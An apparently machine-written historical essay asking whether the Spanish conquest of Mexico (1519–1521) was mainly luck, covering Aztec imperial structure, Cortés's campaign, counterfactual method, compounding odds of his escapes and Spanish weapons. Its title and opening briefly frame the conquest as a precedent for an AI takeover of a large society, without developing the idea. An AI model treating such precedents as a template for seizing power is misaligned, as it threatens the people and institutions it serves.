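# Was the Spanish conquest of Mexico mainly luck? Chance, structural advantage and the analogy with AI takeover

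## What happened in Mexico, and what would it mean to call it luck?

The Spanish conquest of Mexico was a war fought from 1519 to 1521. Hernán Cortés, an adventurer from the Spanish colony of Cuba, led a Spanish force that, with a far larger army of Indigenous allies, captured Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Aztec empire and the site of today's Mexico City. He began his march inland with about 300 Spaniards, against an empire whose armies had defeated more than 300 city-states in the previous 90 years. Historians still disagree about how he won. Some stress steel and gunpowder, others smallpox, the empire's many enemies or Cortés's own leadership, and some suspect he was mostly lucky. Since 2020 the question has also interested people who write about artificial intelligence (AI), because the conquest looks like a precedent for a small newcomer quickly overthrowing a large society.

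### An empire of city-states

Central Mexico in 1519 was crowded with small states. The Nahuas, who spoke Nahuatl, called such a state an *altepetl*, usually translated as "city-state". According to Berdan (2019), in *Late Postclassic Mesoamerican Trade Networks and Imperial Expansion*, an altepetl had a legitimate ruling dynasty, control over local land and labour, a founding legend, a patron god with a temple, and a sense of political independence, whether or not it was in fact independent. These states sometimes fought one another and sometimes formed alliances.

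The Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan, came late to this world. They founded their city in 1325 and learned war and diplomacy in the service of a stronger neighbour, Azcapotzalco. From 1430 they were allied with two other cities, Tetzcoco and Tlacopan, in what historians call the Triple Alliance. The empire these three cities led is usually called the Aztec empire. The *Codex Mendoza*, a painted record, lists 38 provinces that owed the empire tribute, from maize and beans to gold dust and feathered war costumes.

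The three cities ruled most of this territory indirectly. A defeated ruler usually kept his throne if he paid tribute, did not rebel and sent soldiers or other help on request. The archaeologist Michael E. Smith, in Scientific American's *Life in the Provinces of The Aztec Empire*, writes that imperial officials backed a local dynasty as long as its quarterly payments arrived on time. Marriages between ruling families tied the provinces to the centre. Along dangerous borders, the Aztecs often settled for "gifts" and service from states they had never formally conquered.

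Ruling this way took few resources, but it left a subject altepetl with its own ruler, land and fighting men, so it could change sides as a unit. Berdan reports that revolts were fairly frequent and tended to break out when a ruler died or an Aztec army lost a battle. Some enemies held out and never paid tribute, including the Tarascans in the west and Tlaxcala, an independent confederacy in the east that tried to stir up rebellion in nearby Aztec towns. The Mexica described some of their wars as "flower wars", practice battles fought for honour rather than conquest. Berdan takes this description to be propaganda that excused their losses.

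It is harder to establish how much the Aztecs' subjects hated their rule. One popular textbook excerpted in Fitch (2004) describes the Aztecs as controlling their provinces "through terror". Smith's excavations at three sites in Morelos, just south of the Valley of Mexico, suggest that Aztec rule was milder. Commoners there owned imported pottery, obsidian and bronze, and he concludes that the burden of tribute and rents was not excessive, although household wealth at the two rural sites fell after the Aztecs took the region around 1440. But local rulers decided whether to side with Cortés, and household rubbish is poor evidence of what they wanted.

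### The campaign of 1519–1521

Cortés commanded the third Spanish expedition to the coast of Mexico. Francisco Hernández de Córdoba had sailed from Cuba in February 1517 and Juan de Grijalva in April 1518. *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (Hassig 2016) takes its dates for what followed from the conquistadors' accounts, which use the Julian calendar, ten days behind the modern one. Cortés left Cuba on 10 February 1519, landed first in Yucatán and reached the central Gulf coast on 21 April. There he allied with the local Totonacs and founded a fortified settlement, Vera Cruz, against the orders of Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba.

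Fitch's textbooks put Cortés's force at between 450 and 600 men. Cortés mustered 508 on the island of Cozumel, plus about a hundred sailors, so the figures may differ partly because some include the crews. Hassig puts the force at about 450 men, a third of whom stayed behind at Vera Cruz. Cortés also had 16 horses.

On 18 August Cortés marched inland, again against orders, with about 300 Spaniards, 40 or 50 Totonac warriors and 200 porters. On 2 September he reached the border of Tlaxcala, whose soldiers fought him for about three weeks. Cortés had lost more than 45 Spaniards and was nearly out of food when the two sides made an alliance. He claimed the alliance as his victory, but Hassig has no doubt that the Tlaxcalans proposed it. In October, in the city of Cholula, Cortés accused the leaders of plotting to kill his men, assembled them in the main courtyard and massacred the king and hundreds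 of nobles. He entered Tenochtitlan unopposed on 8 November 1519. Six days later he seized the Mexica ruler, Moctezuma, and governed through him for about eight months.

Meanwhile, Velázquez sent a punitive expedition after Cortés. Its commander, Pánfilo de Narváez, landed at Vera Cruz on 20 April 1520. Cortés took 266 Spaniards to the coast and defeated Narváez at the end of May, more by bribery than by fighting. He then absorbed Narváez's army. He had left Pedro de Alvarado in Tenochtitlan with 80 men. Alvarado, who also claimed to have discovered a plot, blocked the exits of the main ceremonial courtyard during the festival of Toxcatl and slaughtered the unarmed Mexica inside. An estimate made some decades later is that 8,000 to 10,000 died.

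The city rose against the Spaniards and besieged them in their quarters. Cortés returned on 24 June with about 1,300 Spaniards and 2,000 Tlaxcalan warriors. He entered unopposed but was then trapped. With most of his powder spent and almost no food left, he fled at midnight on 30 June under cover of a thunderstorm. He lost more than 860 Spaniards and every cannon; fewer than 500 men escaped with him. Moctezuma was already dead. Hassig writes that the Spaniards left his murdered body behind, while the textbooks variously attribute his death to a skirmish, stones thrown by his own people, or the Spaniards.

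The survivors reached Tlaxcala on 11 July, and the Tlaxcalans reaffirmed the alliance. From August the Spaniards attacked nearby Aztec towns. In the autumn smallpox, which had arrived with Narváez's expedition, killed a great many people, including Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahua. On 28 December 1520 Cortés and his allies set out for the Valley of Mexico again. Ixtlilxochitl, a contender for the throne of Tetzcoco, went with them, and when the reigning king fled to Tenochtitlan, Tetzcoco gave them a secure base on the eastern shore of the lake. Between January and April 1521 they fought their way around the lakes to cut the capital off from help. They took several smaller places but were defeated at Ixtapalapa, Tlacopan and Xochimilco.

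On 28 April 1521 Cortés launched 13 brigantines, small warships with oars and sails, each with a light cannon. The assault began on 22 May. Three columns, each with about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 allies, marched to the causeways that joined the island to the mainland. Hassig puts the Spanish share of the attacking forces at no more than one per cent, which fits those figures. By late July, after weeks of back-and-forth fighting, the attackers had entered the city. On 13 August the crew of a brigantine caught the last Mexica ruler, Cuauhtemoc, as he fled in a canoe, and he surrendered to Cortés.

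In 1532 and 1533 Francisco Pizarro, with fewer Spaniards than Cortés had, seized the ruler of the Inca empire in Peru and brought down his state. Two such collapses within a dozen years are hard to attribute to one man's luck. However, Pizarro could draw on Cortés's example, so the two cases are not fully independent.

Most readers know a version of the Mexican war that Cortés shaped. Huber and Schwaller (2025), in *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma*, point out that his letters to King Charles have the plot of an adventure story, in which a small band wins from an almost hopeless position, and that many later writers followed it. The surviving Indigenous texts were all written under colonial rule, most of them decades after the events. Cortés had disobeyed his governor and needed the king's favour, so he had good reason to make his victory look unlikely, and some of the apparent luck may come from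 how he told the story.

### Chance, skill, structure and ignorance

Hassig ends his article by writing that the conquest is "not merely a story of daring martial skill and luck". Skill and luck are different things, and people also stretch the word "luck" to cover lasting advantages and events that nobody can explain.

The thunderstorm on the night of the flight was a chance event, even though meteorology can explain it, because its causes had nothing to do with the war. The nineteenth-century philosopher Augustin Cournot defined chance this way, as the meeting of independent causal chains. Martin returns to Cournot in *Hasard et Histoire* because he thinks philosophers have lacked an adequate definition of chance and so have wavered between seeing history as chaos and seeing it as the work of providence.

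Luck is best defined more narrowly, as events that helped one side and that it neither caused nor could have counted on. The storm fits this definition. Narváez's landing is harder to classify. It left Cortés with roughly a thousand extra Spaniards, which he could not have planned for. But Velázquez sent Narváez because Cortés had disobeyed him, so Cortés had brought the expedition on himself, and he gained its men through bribery, which is skill. The landing also drew him away from Tenochtitlan at the moment when Alvarado set off the revolt, and anyone who counts it as Spanish luck has to count that harm as well.

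A structural advantage is a lasting condition that favours one side regardless of who leads it or how single events turn out. Spanish guns and crossbows could disrupt a massed formation at a distance that local weapons could not match, and they would have done so under another captain. Another captain could also have used Tlaxcala's long war with the Aztecs, which Tlaxcala was losing in 1519 by Hassig's account. Such conditions differ from luck because they would still have been there for a second attempt, though they are easy to mistake for it because Cortés did nothing to create them.

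People also call an event lucky when they don't know what caused it. Nobody knows for certain why Moctezuma let the Spaniards into his capital. Five of Fitch's six textbooks include the story that he or his subjects took Cortés for the returning god Quetzalcoatl, several of them with visible doubt. Hassig thinks the decision was at least partly political, because the Mexica had more than enough elite warriors at hand to drive off 300 men. Calling the Spaniards' entry "lucky" only indicates that an explanation is missing. Collett, writing on chance and structure in history, describes a view associated with the French mathematician Laplace, that a complete account of the starting conditions would make the whole course of history predictable, in which case all luck would be ignorance.

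But that would not settle the historian's question. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* argues that to ask whether an outcome was inevitable is to ask whether most of the paths open at the time led to it. Whether the world is deterministic is a separate question. Scholars usually call an outcome's dependence on the path taken "contingency", but they use the word loosely, and *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* collects uses ranging from chance and unpredictability to free will. The most workable definition is in *Historical contingency* (Ben-Menahem 1997), which distinguishes contingency from chance and proposes that an event is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, meaning the more a small change beforehand would have altered the outcome.

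Whether the conquest depended on an event is a separate question from whether that event was luck. Hassig believes that attrition alone would soon have destroyed Cortés's force if the Tlaxcalans had kept fighting in September 1519. Much therefore depended on their choice to stop, but they chose deliberately, having seen what Spanish weapons could do to a battle line and wanting to use them against the Aztecs. The storm, by contrast, was good luck for the Spaniards, but they might have escaped without it.

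### The farming calendar as an example

Large armies in central Mexico fought between early December and early April. For the rest of the year the commoners who filled the ranks were needed in the fields, food stocks were lower, and from about June rain spoiled the roads and swelled the rivers. Cortés reached the coast on 21 April 1519, just after the season had ended, when the Aztecs could not send a large force that far. Hassig calls him fortunate, which is the right word from the Spanish point of view, because Cortés had not planned the timing and, as a newcomer, could hardly have known about the season.

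The timing of Cortés's arrival in 1519 was lucky for him, but it was a structural advantage for Spaniards in general. The Aztec war season ended every spring, and Spanish sailings clustered between late winter and early summer because hurricanes made the Gulf dangerous from June to November. An expedition that sailed when Spanish captains preferred to sail therefore had a good chance of arriving as the Aztec armies went home or soon afterwards, whoever commanded it. Narváez, for example, landed on 20 April 1520, a day short of a year after Cortés.

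Hassig also credits Cortés with skill. He argues that Cortés came to understand the war season and timed his moves to it, attacking when his opponents were dispersed and keeping quiet when they were assembled. His evidence is the pattern of dates, which is suggestive for the attacks of August 1520 but weaker for the winter before, when Cortés had good reason to stay quiet in Tenochtitlan anyway because he was holding its ruler hostage. One of the textbooks goes further and lists "timing" among the Spaniards' qualities, alongside boldness and technology. However it is classified, the calendar should not be given too much weight. Hassig allows that politics may have mattered more in the muted Aztec response to the landing, and in June 1520, well outside the war season, the Mexica still raised enough men to force the Spaniards out of the city.

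### Three outcomes

How contingent the conquest looks also depends on which event we are explaining and how finely we describe it. *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (Ben-Menahem, 2009) discusses this link between contingency and description, and treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability. People who argue about "the conquest" often mean different things: the fall of Tenochtitlan, Spanish rule over Mexico, or the collapse of the Indigenous population in the century that followed.

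The fall of Tenochtitlan was a single military event that small things could have changed. Hassig thinks the siege would almost certainly have turned against the Spaniards if it had lasted even a few more weeks, because they were running out of gunpowder. He also holds that Spanish expansion onto the mainland was probably inevitable in some sense, and that it hardly matters whether the conquest came in 1521 or a few years earlier or later. These views are compatible, since the Spaniards may have come close to failing in August 1521 and still have been likely to take the city within that generation.

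Spanish rule over Mexico took much longer to establish than the siege of Tenochtitlan, and it rested on more than that victory. Huber and Schwaller stress that the conquest of central Mexico was "far from being over" in 1521. Four years later, when Cortés had Cuauhtemoc executed on a march to Honduras, the Spaniards and their Nahua allies still lacked full control of the region. According to one of Fitch's textbooks, most of central Mexico was under Spanish control by 1535, while the historian Matthew Restall dates the wider Spanish–Mesoamerican war from 1517 to 1550. Even then colonial rule was fragile and full of gaps, and Huber and Schwaller suggest that its flexibility helped it to last for roughly 300 years. A lucky escape in 1520 explains little of this longevity compared with bargains with local rulers, of the kind the Aztecs had also relied on.

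The population collapse had its own causes. Its scale is uncertain because nobody knows the starting population well. One textbook gives the society that Cortés faced about 21 million people, and Smith puts the Valley of Mexico alone at nearly one million. Imported disease caused much of the loss, and people kept dying from it after the war ended. Huber and Schwaller cite genetic work that recovered *Salmonella enterica* from victims of another great epidemic, which began in 1545, long after the siege. They class the lethal effect of European diseases among the conquest's "contingent factors". That effect was certainly luck for the Spaniards, who neither understood nor directed it. But it was much less contingent in Ben-Menahem's sense, because regular contact with Europeans would sooner or later have brought their diseases to Mexico even if Cortés had died on the causeway in 1520. War and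 forced labour under Spanish rule made the losses worse, which is one of the few ways in which this third outcome depended on the other two.

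## How close did Cortés come to failing, and how do historians test it?

Cortés came close to failing several times. The governor of Cuba tried to recall him before he sailed, some of his own men plotted to go home, the Tlaxcalans nearly destroyed his force, and a larger Spanish army landed to arrest him. The Mexica drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and briefly seized him a year later to the day. To say that the conquest depended on any one of these episodes is to make a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened if something had gone differently, and such claims are hard to check. Failure here means not taking Tenochtitlan in 1521. Whether Spain would have conquered Mexico later anyway is a separate question.

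### Removing one cause at a time

Hassig (2001), in *Counterfactuals and revisionism in historical explanation*, set out a way to test such claims, with Mexico as his main example. The historian names the event that supposedly made the difference, changes it and as little else as possible, and works out what the people involved would probably have done next. If the outcome changes, the event was pivotal, but if it stays much the same, the historian has picked the wrong cause. Hassig concluded from this test, for example, that Spanish firearms were probably not essential, because Cortés returned to attack the city after losing all his cannon.

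The minimal rewrite rule is to change as little of history as possible in a counterfactual. Each change has its own consequences, and nobody can follow them all when a historian makes two or three changes at once. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, traces the rule to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that people's behaviour becomes less predictable the more we disturb their values, goals and circumstances.

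This rule leads Hassig to reject some counterfactuals. One is that the Aztecs organised their alliances very differently and so repelled the Spaniards for good. That would have changed the result, but it would also have changed Aztec society so much that nobody could say how its leaders would have reacted to a Spanish landing. Changing a condition that everybody can see causes a similar problem, because it changes much else too. If clouds had covered the French coast on D-Day and kept Allied aircraft from supporting the invasion, both sides would have seen the clouds and changed their plans.

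Hassig also rejects changes whose effects would soon have worn off. If Cortés alone had died, and his men had come back with reinforcements under another captain bent on conquest, his death would only have delayed it. Working through such a case is still useful because it indicates that the moment was not a turning point.

The best counterfactuals change a decision or accident that nobody involved could have foreseen, because everyone then behaves as they really did until that moment. It also helps if the change stops something instead of starting it. Giving Richard III the horse he was calling for opens up more possibilities than anyone could follow. If we suppose instead that Cortés was killed at a particular time and place, we can at least say what would have ended, though not much about what would have come next.

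The Mexican sources limit how far this method can go. People at the time recorded striking effects but often missed the causes, so historians have to infer the causes from the effects. There is also no transcript of any Aztec council, which makes counterfactuals about Moctezuma's private thoughts unconvincing. Hassig instead looks at what other groups did in similar circumstances. The historian Niall Ferguson proposed a stricter rule, allowing only alternatives that people considered and recorded at the time. Lebow objects that this would exclude accidents, illnesses and impulsive acts, which are often the most believable things to change. In Mexico, it would also leave historians with the Spaniards' options and hardly any of the Aztecs'.

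### Six criteria and a blind spot

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out a longer list of six requirements in their 1996 book on counterfactuals in world politics. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki 2020) discusses all six. A good counterfactual should state clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow. Its assumptions should be consistent with one another and with the change. It should respect the minimal rewrite rule. The links between the change and the result should agree with well-established theory and with well-established statistics, and they should have implications that someone can test elsewhere.

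The second requirement is the least obvious, and the standard illustration comes from economic history. Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because inventors would have developed the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a society able to build cars that early would surely have built railways too. Fogel might still have been right about growth, but his assumption about the engine undercut his premise of an America without railways.

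For Mexico, the last requirement may be the most useful. The claim that Cortés's army would have broken up without him rests on the idea that such companies generally depended on their captains. Historians can test this by looking at other expeditions whose captains died.

Lebow doubts that historians can meet the demand for established theory, because the social sciences have few generally accepted laws and no theory of politics covers accidents and illnesses. He and Virmajoki also think the minimal rewrite rule has exceptions. Lebow thinks it matters more how realistic the changes are than how many there are. Virmajoki points out that a far-fetched change can still identify a real cause, though it is harder to assess because we have no similar cases to compare it with.

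This exception matters for Mexico because structural advantages are hard to remove with a small change. No small change to 1519 would have given the Aztecs steel swords or immunity to smallpox. Lebow calls changes that large "miracle" counterfactuals, and he thinks they are legitimate for exploring a theory but not for showing that history nearly went another way. A historian who considers only small changes will therefore test only incidents, and is likely to conclude that incidents decided everything. Such a test can show that the conquest depended on one soldier's courage, but we need comparisons with other wars to tell whether it also depended on his sword.

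Ben-Menahem's *Historical contingency* treats contingency as a matter of degree, so a single successful counterfactual is also a poor measure of it. Finding one small change that would have saved Tenochtitlan shows only that the outcome was sensitive at that point. To judge how sensitive it was overall, we would have to consider the many small changes that would have made no difference, and few people write about those. Her definition also lets human decisions make a difference without first settling whether people have free will, which is useful for studying a war whose course depended so often on decisions.

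### The case against "what if"

Many historians distrust counterfactuals. A. J. P. Taylor, whom Lebow quotes, thought that a historian "should never deal in speculation about what did not happen". The best-known argument against them comes from E. H. Carr, the historian of Soviet Russia, in *What Is History?* Carr argued that historians should look for causes from which people can learn something useful, and set accidents aside because they teach nothing general. By that standard, a Spaniard's narrow escape on a causeway would teach nothing about how empires fall. Times Higher Education's *Mullahs and kulaks* connects Carr's view with his twenty years in the British Foreign Office, where officials valued knowledge that could guide policy.

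*History and Causality. Notorious E. H. Carr* discusses the philosopher Michael Oakeshott's complaint that Carr had committed himself to ordering history in advance, because he admitted only causes that fitted a "rational explanation". In *The Two Faces of E.H. Carr*, Richard Evans writes that it always seemed wrong to him to tie causes to future policy, as Carr did. But Evans also criticizes speculative history, largely because a writer changes one event and then narrates decades of consequences as if no further accident could interfere.

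The usual reply to the sceptics is that historians cannot avoid counterfactuals. Fearon, in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991), notes that scholars routinely judge a cause by imagining a case without it. Saying that smallpox caused the fall of Tenochtitlan implies that the city would probably have held out without it. Lebow points out that Carr himself relied on a counterfactual when he maintained that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, since this implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

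Carr's own purpose, drawing general lessons from history, also gives historians a reason to study accidents. We can trust a lesson from the conquest, such as one about small armies and large empires, only if we know how much of the result was accidental. We can't know that if we set the accidents aside at the start.

Evans's complaint is harder to answer, and he is right about long chains of events. Lebow calculates that if each of five steps in a counterfactual has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a chance of about 3%. Hassig opens his article by asking whether an Aztec-derived state might still exist in Mexico if the governor of Cuba had acted faster, and nobody can answer that with any confidence. It is much easier to judge whether Cortés would have marched inland in 1519, because that is only a step or two from the change.

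### The crises of 1519 and 1520

Governor Velázquez had authorised the expedition and helped to pay for it, but he grew suspicious of Cortés and decided to replace him. Somebody warned Cortés, who sailed just before Velázquez reached the harbour. Hassig thinks a more obedient captain would have explored the coast without settling or marching inland. There is some evidence for this, because Grijalva had reached the same stretch of coast in 1518, met Aztecs there and gone home. Of all the crises, this one would have taken the smallest change to reverse, since the warning only had to come later, but that would have stopped only this expedition.

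The first mutiny came on the Mexican coast. The expedition had done the exploring and trading that Governor Velázquez had authorised, and many of the men wanted to return to Cuba. Hassig describes how Cortés responded in a popular essay in Weapons and Warfare's *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521*. Cortés founded a town and appointed its council, which declared that Velázquez's authority had lapsed and elected Cortés captain directly under the king. He sent one ship to Spain with all the gold collected so far and scuttled the other ten. He also tried some of the ringleaders for treason and sentenced several to death. In 1521, in the Valley of Mexico, he put down another plot by hanging its leader.

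If the first group had gone home, the remaining Spaniards would probably have been too few to march inland. But a successful mutiny would have required a bigger change in events than a late warning, because dozens of men would have had to act together against a commander who was watching for trouble. Cortés also dealt with both plots himself, through inventive use of the law and force, so he survived them more by skill than by luck. It is hard to say how close either plot came to succeeding, since the accounts come mostly from his side.

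In September 1519 Cortés was in much greater danger. The Spaniards chased a small party of armed Tlaxcalans into an ambush and escaped only because of their superior firepower. Over the next few days Cortés kept offering peace, but the Tlaxcalan commander wanted to keep fighting. The four rulers of the confederacy overruled him, partly because of a power struggle among themselves. Hassig thinks Cortés and his men would probably all have died if the rulers had decided otherwise.

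This is close to an ideal case for the test. A few men made the decision, and at least one powerful person argued for the opposite. The Spaniards had too few men to mount an effective offensive, so they could not have forced a different result. The main uncertainty is whether Cortés could have retreated to the coast before his food ran out.

Cholula was another near failure only if the Spanish accounts are true, and Hassig doesn't believe them. They say that the city's leaders planned to massacre the Spaniards with the help of a hidden Aztec army of 50,000, and that Cortés survived only because Marina, an Indigenous woman travelling with the expedition, learned of the plot. But most Aztec men were in the fields at that time of year. The army was reported three days after the Spaniards arrived, which was barely enough time for a messenger to reach Tenochtitlan, let alone for anyone to raise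 and supply soldiers. The Spaniards also claimed to have found concealed pits with sharpened stakes, but these were a standard European defence against cavalry, and Mexico had no horses before the Spaniards arrived. Hassig concludes that Cortés planned the massacre of the Cholulans himself, to protect his route to the coast and punish an enemy of his new allies.

Hassig calls this kind of argument "causal revisionism". It accepts that the event happened but challenges the cause that the sources give for it. If he is right, Cortés did not narrowly escape disaster at Cholula. A commander who has just killed hundreds of unarmed men has a motive to claim that they were about to kill him, so the other episodes on the list should also be treated with caution.

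Narváez arrived the next spring with 19 ships and more than 800 soldiers, when Cortés had 266 men with him. Hassig argues that a less gullible commander could easily have captured Cortés and ended his expedition. He may well be right about Cortés, but Narváez would then have been in Mexico with a large army while Alvarado's men still held Moctezuma in Tenochtitlan. We do not know that Narváez would have gone home. By Hassig's own standard, this counterfactual is weaker than it looks because another captain might quickly have taken Cortés's place.

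A counterfactual about the flight from Tenochtitlan could remove the thunderstorm or strengthen the Mexica pursuit. Removing the storm raises the D-Day problem, because both sides could see the weather. On a clear night Cortés might have waited, though not for long, since he had almost no food left. The Mexica had raised the causeway bridges, so the Spaniards carried portable wooden spans. The Mexica soon discovered the Spaniards, and only about a third of the force escaped. In his essay in Weapons and Warfare, Hassig writes that few if any would have survived an immediate and continuous attack. That is probably true, but the Mexica did go on attacking the column for days, so we would have to explain why they would have pressed harder.

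The Spaniards' arrival in Tlaxcala eleven days later also belongs on the list. All the Spaniards were wounded, and more than a thousand Tlaxcalans had died in the retreat. The rulers of Tlaxcala could have decided that the alliance was a mistake and killed the survivors, and no small stroke of luck would have saved Cortés if they had. As in September 1519, his life depended on how valuable a few Indigenous rulers thought he was.

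### The causeway on 30 June 1521

Hassig's strongest example comes from the siege. By the end of June 1521 the Spaniards had been fighting along the causeways for more than a month, under attack from barricades in front and canoes on both sides. The Mexica removed bridges to open gaps in the road and built barricades on the far side. A force that crossed a gap could be cut off by the water behind it, so Cortés had ordered his men to fill each gap before advancing.

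On 30 June, on the causeway to Tlacopan, the Mexica pretended to flee. Cortés and his men fought across several gaps, then chased them over another without filling it. The Mexica turned and drove the attackers back against the water in disorder. Cortés was wounded in the leg, and four warriors seized him and began to drag him away. A soldier called Cristóbal de Olea killed all four and freed him, but died doing so.

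The Mexica captured 68 other Spaniards and killed many more. They sacrificed ten immediately and threw their heads into the Spanish lines. That night the men in the camps heard drums from the Great Temple and saw their companions forced to dance for Huitzilopochtli, the Mexica god of war, before priests cut out their hearts. The Mexica skinned the dead men's faces, tanned the skin with the beards still attached and sent it to tributary towns as a warning.

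Most of the Indigenous allies then left. The Mexica besieged the Spanish camps for four days. Cortés held his men together in defensive positions, where their weapons worked best. When the allies saw that he had not been beaten, they came back and the siege of Tenochtitlan went on.

Hassig asks what would have happened without Olea. The Mexica would have sacrificed Cortés with the others. The allies would have left, as they did, but would have had no reason to return. The remaining Spaniards would probably have split into factions, withdrawn to the coast and sailed for Cuba. This scenario changes only what one man did in a few moments of fighting, which nobody on either side could have predicted.

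The first step is fairly secure but not certain, because another soldier might have reached Cortés. Hassig makes a similar point about Cholula, where somebody else might have discovered the supposed plot if Marina had failed to report it. The later steps are weaker. Alvarado, Olid and Sandoval had each led a column of about 200 Spaniards since May, so the army had other experienced officers. But the recent plot shows that the Spaniards were divided, and without Cortés they might well have quarrelled over whether to stay.

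Hassig's 2016 article makes his earlier account of the allies less convincing. In it, he suggests that Indigenous leaders were probably in command whenever large forces fought, and that the allies stayed because Spanish firearms could break the Mexica lines. If so, they needed Spanish gunners more than Cortés, and might have returned to any Spaniards who held out for those four days. Suppose, for illustration, that there was an 80% chance of the allies staying away, an 80% chance of the Spaniards then splitting, and an 80% chance of this leading to a retreat. The chance of all three would be about 51%. Cortés's death would have put the siege in serious danger, but I would not call its failure certain.

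### Adding up the escapes

A commander can be likely to survive each crisis in a campaign but unlikely to survive them all. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Cortés faced five independent crises and had an 80% chance of surviving each. His chance of surviving all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With a 90% chance in each crisis, it would be about 59%.

The real crises depended on one another. Cortés's escape from Velázquez in 1519 led Velázquez to send Narváez after him in 1520, and Narváez's landing led to the revolt and the flight. Surviving one crisis could make the next one worse, as when Cortés took over Narváez's army and then had more than a thousand Spaniards to feed in a besieged palace. It could also help him later, as when the alliance that ended the fighting at Tlaxcala in 1519 gave him somewhere to retreat to in 1520.

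The same commander also faced every crisis, so his chances of surviving each one can't simply be multiplied together. Suppose Cortés was equally likely to be an exceptional leader, with a 95% chance of surviving each crisis, or an ordinary one, with a 65% chance. His chance in the first crisis is still 80%, but his chance of surviving all five rises from 33% to about 44%, because an exceptional leader would usually survive them all. Surviving the first four would make it much more likely that he was exceptional, raising his chance in the fifth to about 90%. In the extreme case, where whatever saved him once would save him every time, his overall chance is the full 80%.

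The number of crises is also partly the historian's choice. Counting the two mutinies separately and adding the return to Tlaxcala in July 1520 would raise the total from five to seven. With an 80% chance of getting through each one, Cortés's overall chance of success would then drop to 21%.

Lists of this kind affect people's judgement too. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts how inevitable the course of the Cuban missile crisis had been. Some experts also saw three points at which events might have gone differently, and others saw those points with arguments for why each was plausible. The more of this material the experts saw, the more contingent they judged the crisis to be. Knowing the outcome has the opposite effect. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know an outcome have trouble remembering that they were ever unsure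 about it. So we can't simply trust our sense of how close Cortés came to failing.

A list of Spanish near-disasters is also one-sided because it leaves out the Aztecs' missed chances and bad luck, some of which came when Cortés was in no immediate danger. Cuitlahua, who took the throne after Moctezuma's death, ruled for only 80 days before smallpox killed him, and the Mexica had three rulers in less than six months. Some of the missed chances may not have been real, however. In his essay in Weapons and Warfare, Hassig says that a massive Aztec attack on the coast in 1519 would have ended or delayed the conquest, but his later work on the farming calendar suggests that no such attack was possible then.

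Such a list also leaves out the Spaniards' bad luck and blunders. If Alvarado had not attacked the festival, Cortés might have kept ruling through Moctezuma and taken the city with far less fighting. To estimate how likely the conquest was, we would have to count these easier routes to victory as well as the points where it nearly failed. Nobody has a complete list of either, so the calculation is useful mainly as a warning against judging the whole war by its most dramatic day.

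### Why the month mattered more than the year

Hassig argues that the year of the conquest mattered little but the time of year was crucial. Because of the farming calendar, the same clash could have gone differently a few months later. Although the Tlaxcalans who met Cortés in September 1519 were defending their own border and did not need to send an army far, relatively few men were available at that time of year. Cortés would probably have met a larger force in January.

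Cuitlahua also came to the throne at a bad time of year. A new Aztec ruler needed a successful war to reassert his power over the tributary towns, but in the summer of 1520 the men were in their fields. Cuitlahua died in early December, just as the war season was beginning.

The siege of 1521 is harder to explain, because Cortés seems to have chosen the worst possible time for it. The assault began on 22 May, or about the start of June by the modern calendar, when his allies were needed at home to farm. The lakes around the city were only one to four metres deep. Their level varied by more than two metres over the year and was then at its lowest, which was bad for the brigantines because they needed deeper water than canoes.

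Hassig explains the timing of the campaign by the supply of men and gunpowder by sea. Cortés could expect few ships during the hurricane season, and Hassig thinks this is why he did not set out for the Valley of Mexico until 28 December 1520, although the Tlaxcalans had been ready for nearly a month. The delay gave ships time to reach the coast, and by the start of the siege the number of Spaniards had more than doubled. If Cortés had stopped when the war season ended in April, he probably could not have resumed until the following January, and the Mexica would have had months to rearm and win back wavering towns. So he continued the campaign, apparently without telling his allies that the gunpowder might run out.

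Hassig's evidence is indirect. He admits that the conquistadors recorded ship arrivals poorly, and he infers much of the traffic from the growth of the army. But his account explains two otherwise puzzling decisions. A summer siege also had some advantages. The allies' fields lay safely behind their lines, while the Mexica were cut off from most of theirs, and tributary towns were unlikely to send soldiers during the farming season.

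The season also strengthens the case that the causeway fight was a turning point. When the allies went home after 30 June, they had crops to tend and a defeat to worry about. If Cortés had died that day, another Spanish captain would have had to overcome both concerns to bring them back.

Hassig's claim about the year is less secure. A delay of a few years would probably have made little difference to Spanish weapons or ambitions, but Tlaxcala might have been defeated by then. Hassig himself writes in Weapons and Warfare that the Aztecs had completely encircled it and that its defeat was only a matter of time. If the Spaniards had arrived after that defeat, they would have had to find another ally of the same size or fight without one.

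## How much did steel, horses, guns and ships decide?

The Tlaxcalans wanted Cortés as an ally largely for his weapons, but he did not have many. A HistoryNet article on the Tlaxcalan battles lists 32 crossbows, 15 harquebuses (heavy matchlock muskets), four falconets (light cannon) and 17 horses for the 300 Spaniards who marched inland. Six larger cannon stayed at Vera Cruz, and the 13 brigantines came two years later. How much this arsenal could decide the war depended on the weapon and where the Spaniards used it.

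### Steel against obsidian

Mexican warriors fought at close quarters with the *macuahuitl*, a wooden sword edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass. Obsidian is sharper than steel, and Tlaxcalan warriors reportedly beheaded two horses, each with a single stroke. The blades broke easily, though warriors could replace them quickly. A macuahuitl could only slash, whereas a steel sword could also stab, which probably helped against the local armour, a quilted cotton jerkin five to eight centimetres thick. The quilting absorbed slashes so well that many Spaniards later wore it instead of their own armour.

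Few Spaniards could afford full plate. Most had a helmet and some mixture of plate, mail and leather, which left the face and neck exposed. Stone arrowheads also shattered against breastplates and sprayed splinters into the wearers' eyes. Armour still kept each day's deaths low. In the first clash at Tlaxcala, the Spaniards claimed to have killed 17 men and suffered four serious wounds, one of them fatal. They also claimed to kill 20 or 25 enemies for every man they lost, but HistoryNet argues that they exaggerated, since at that rate Cortés would have won. After several days of fighting, most of the surviving Spaniards were wounded.

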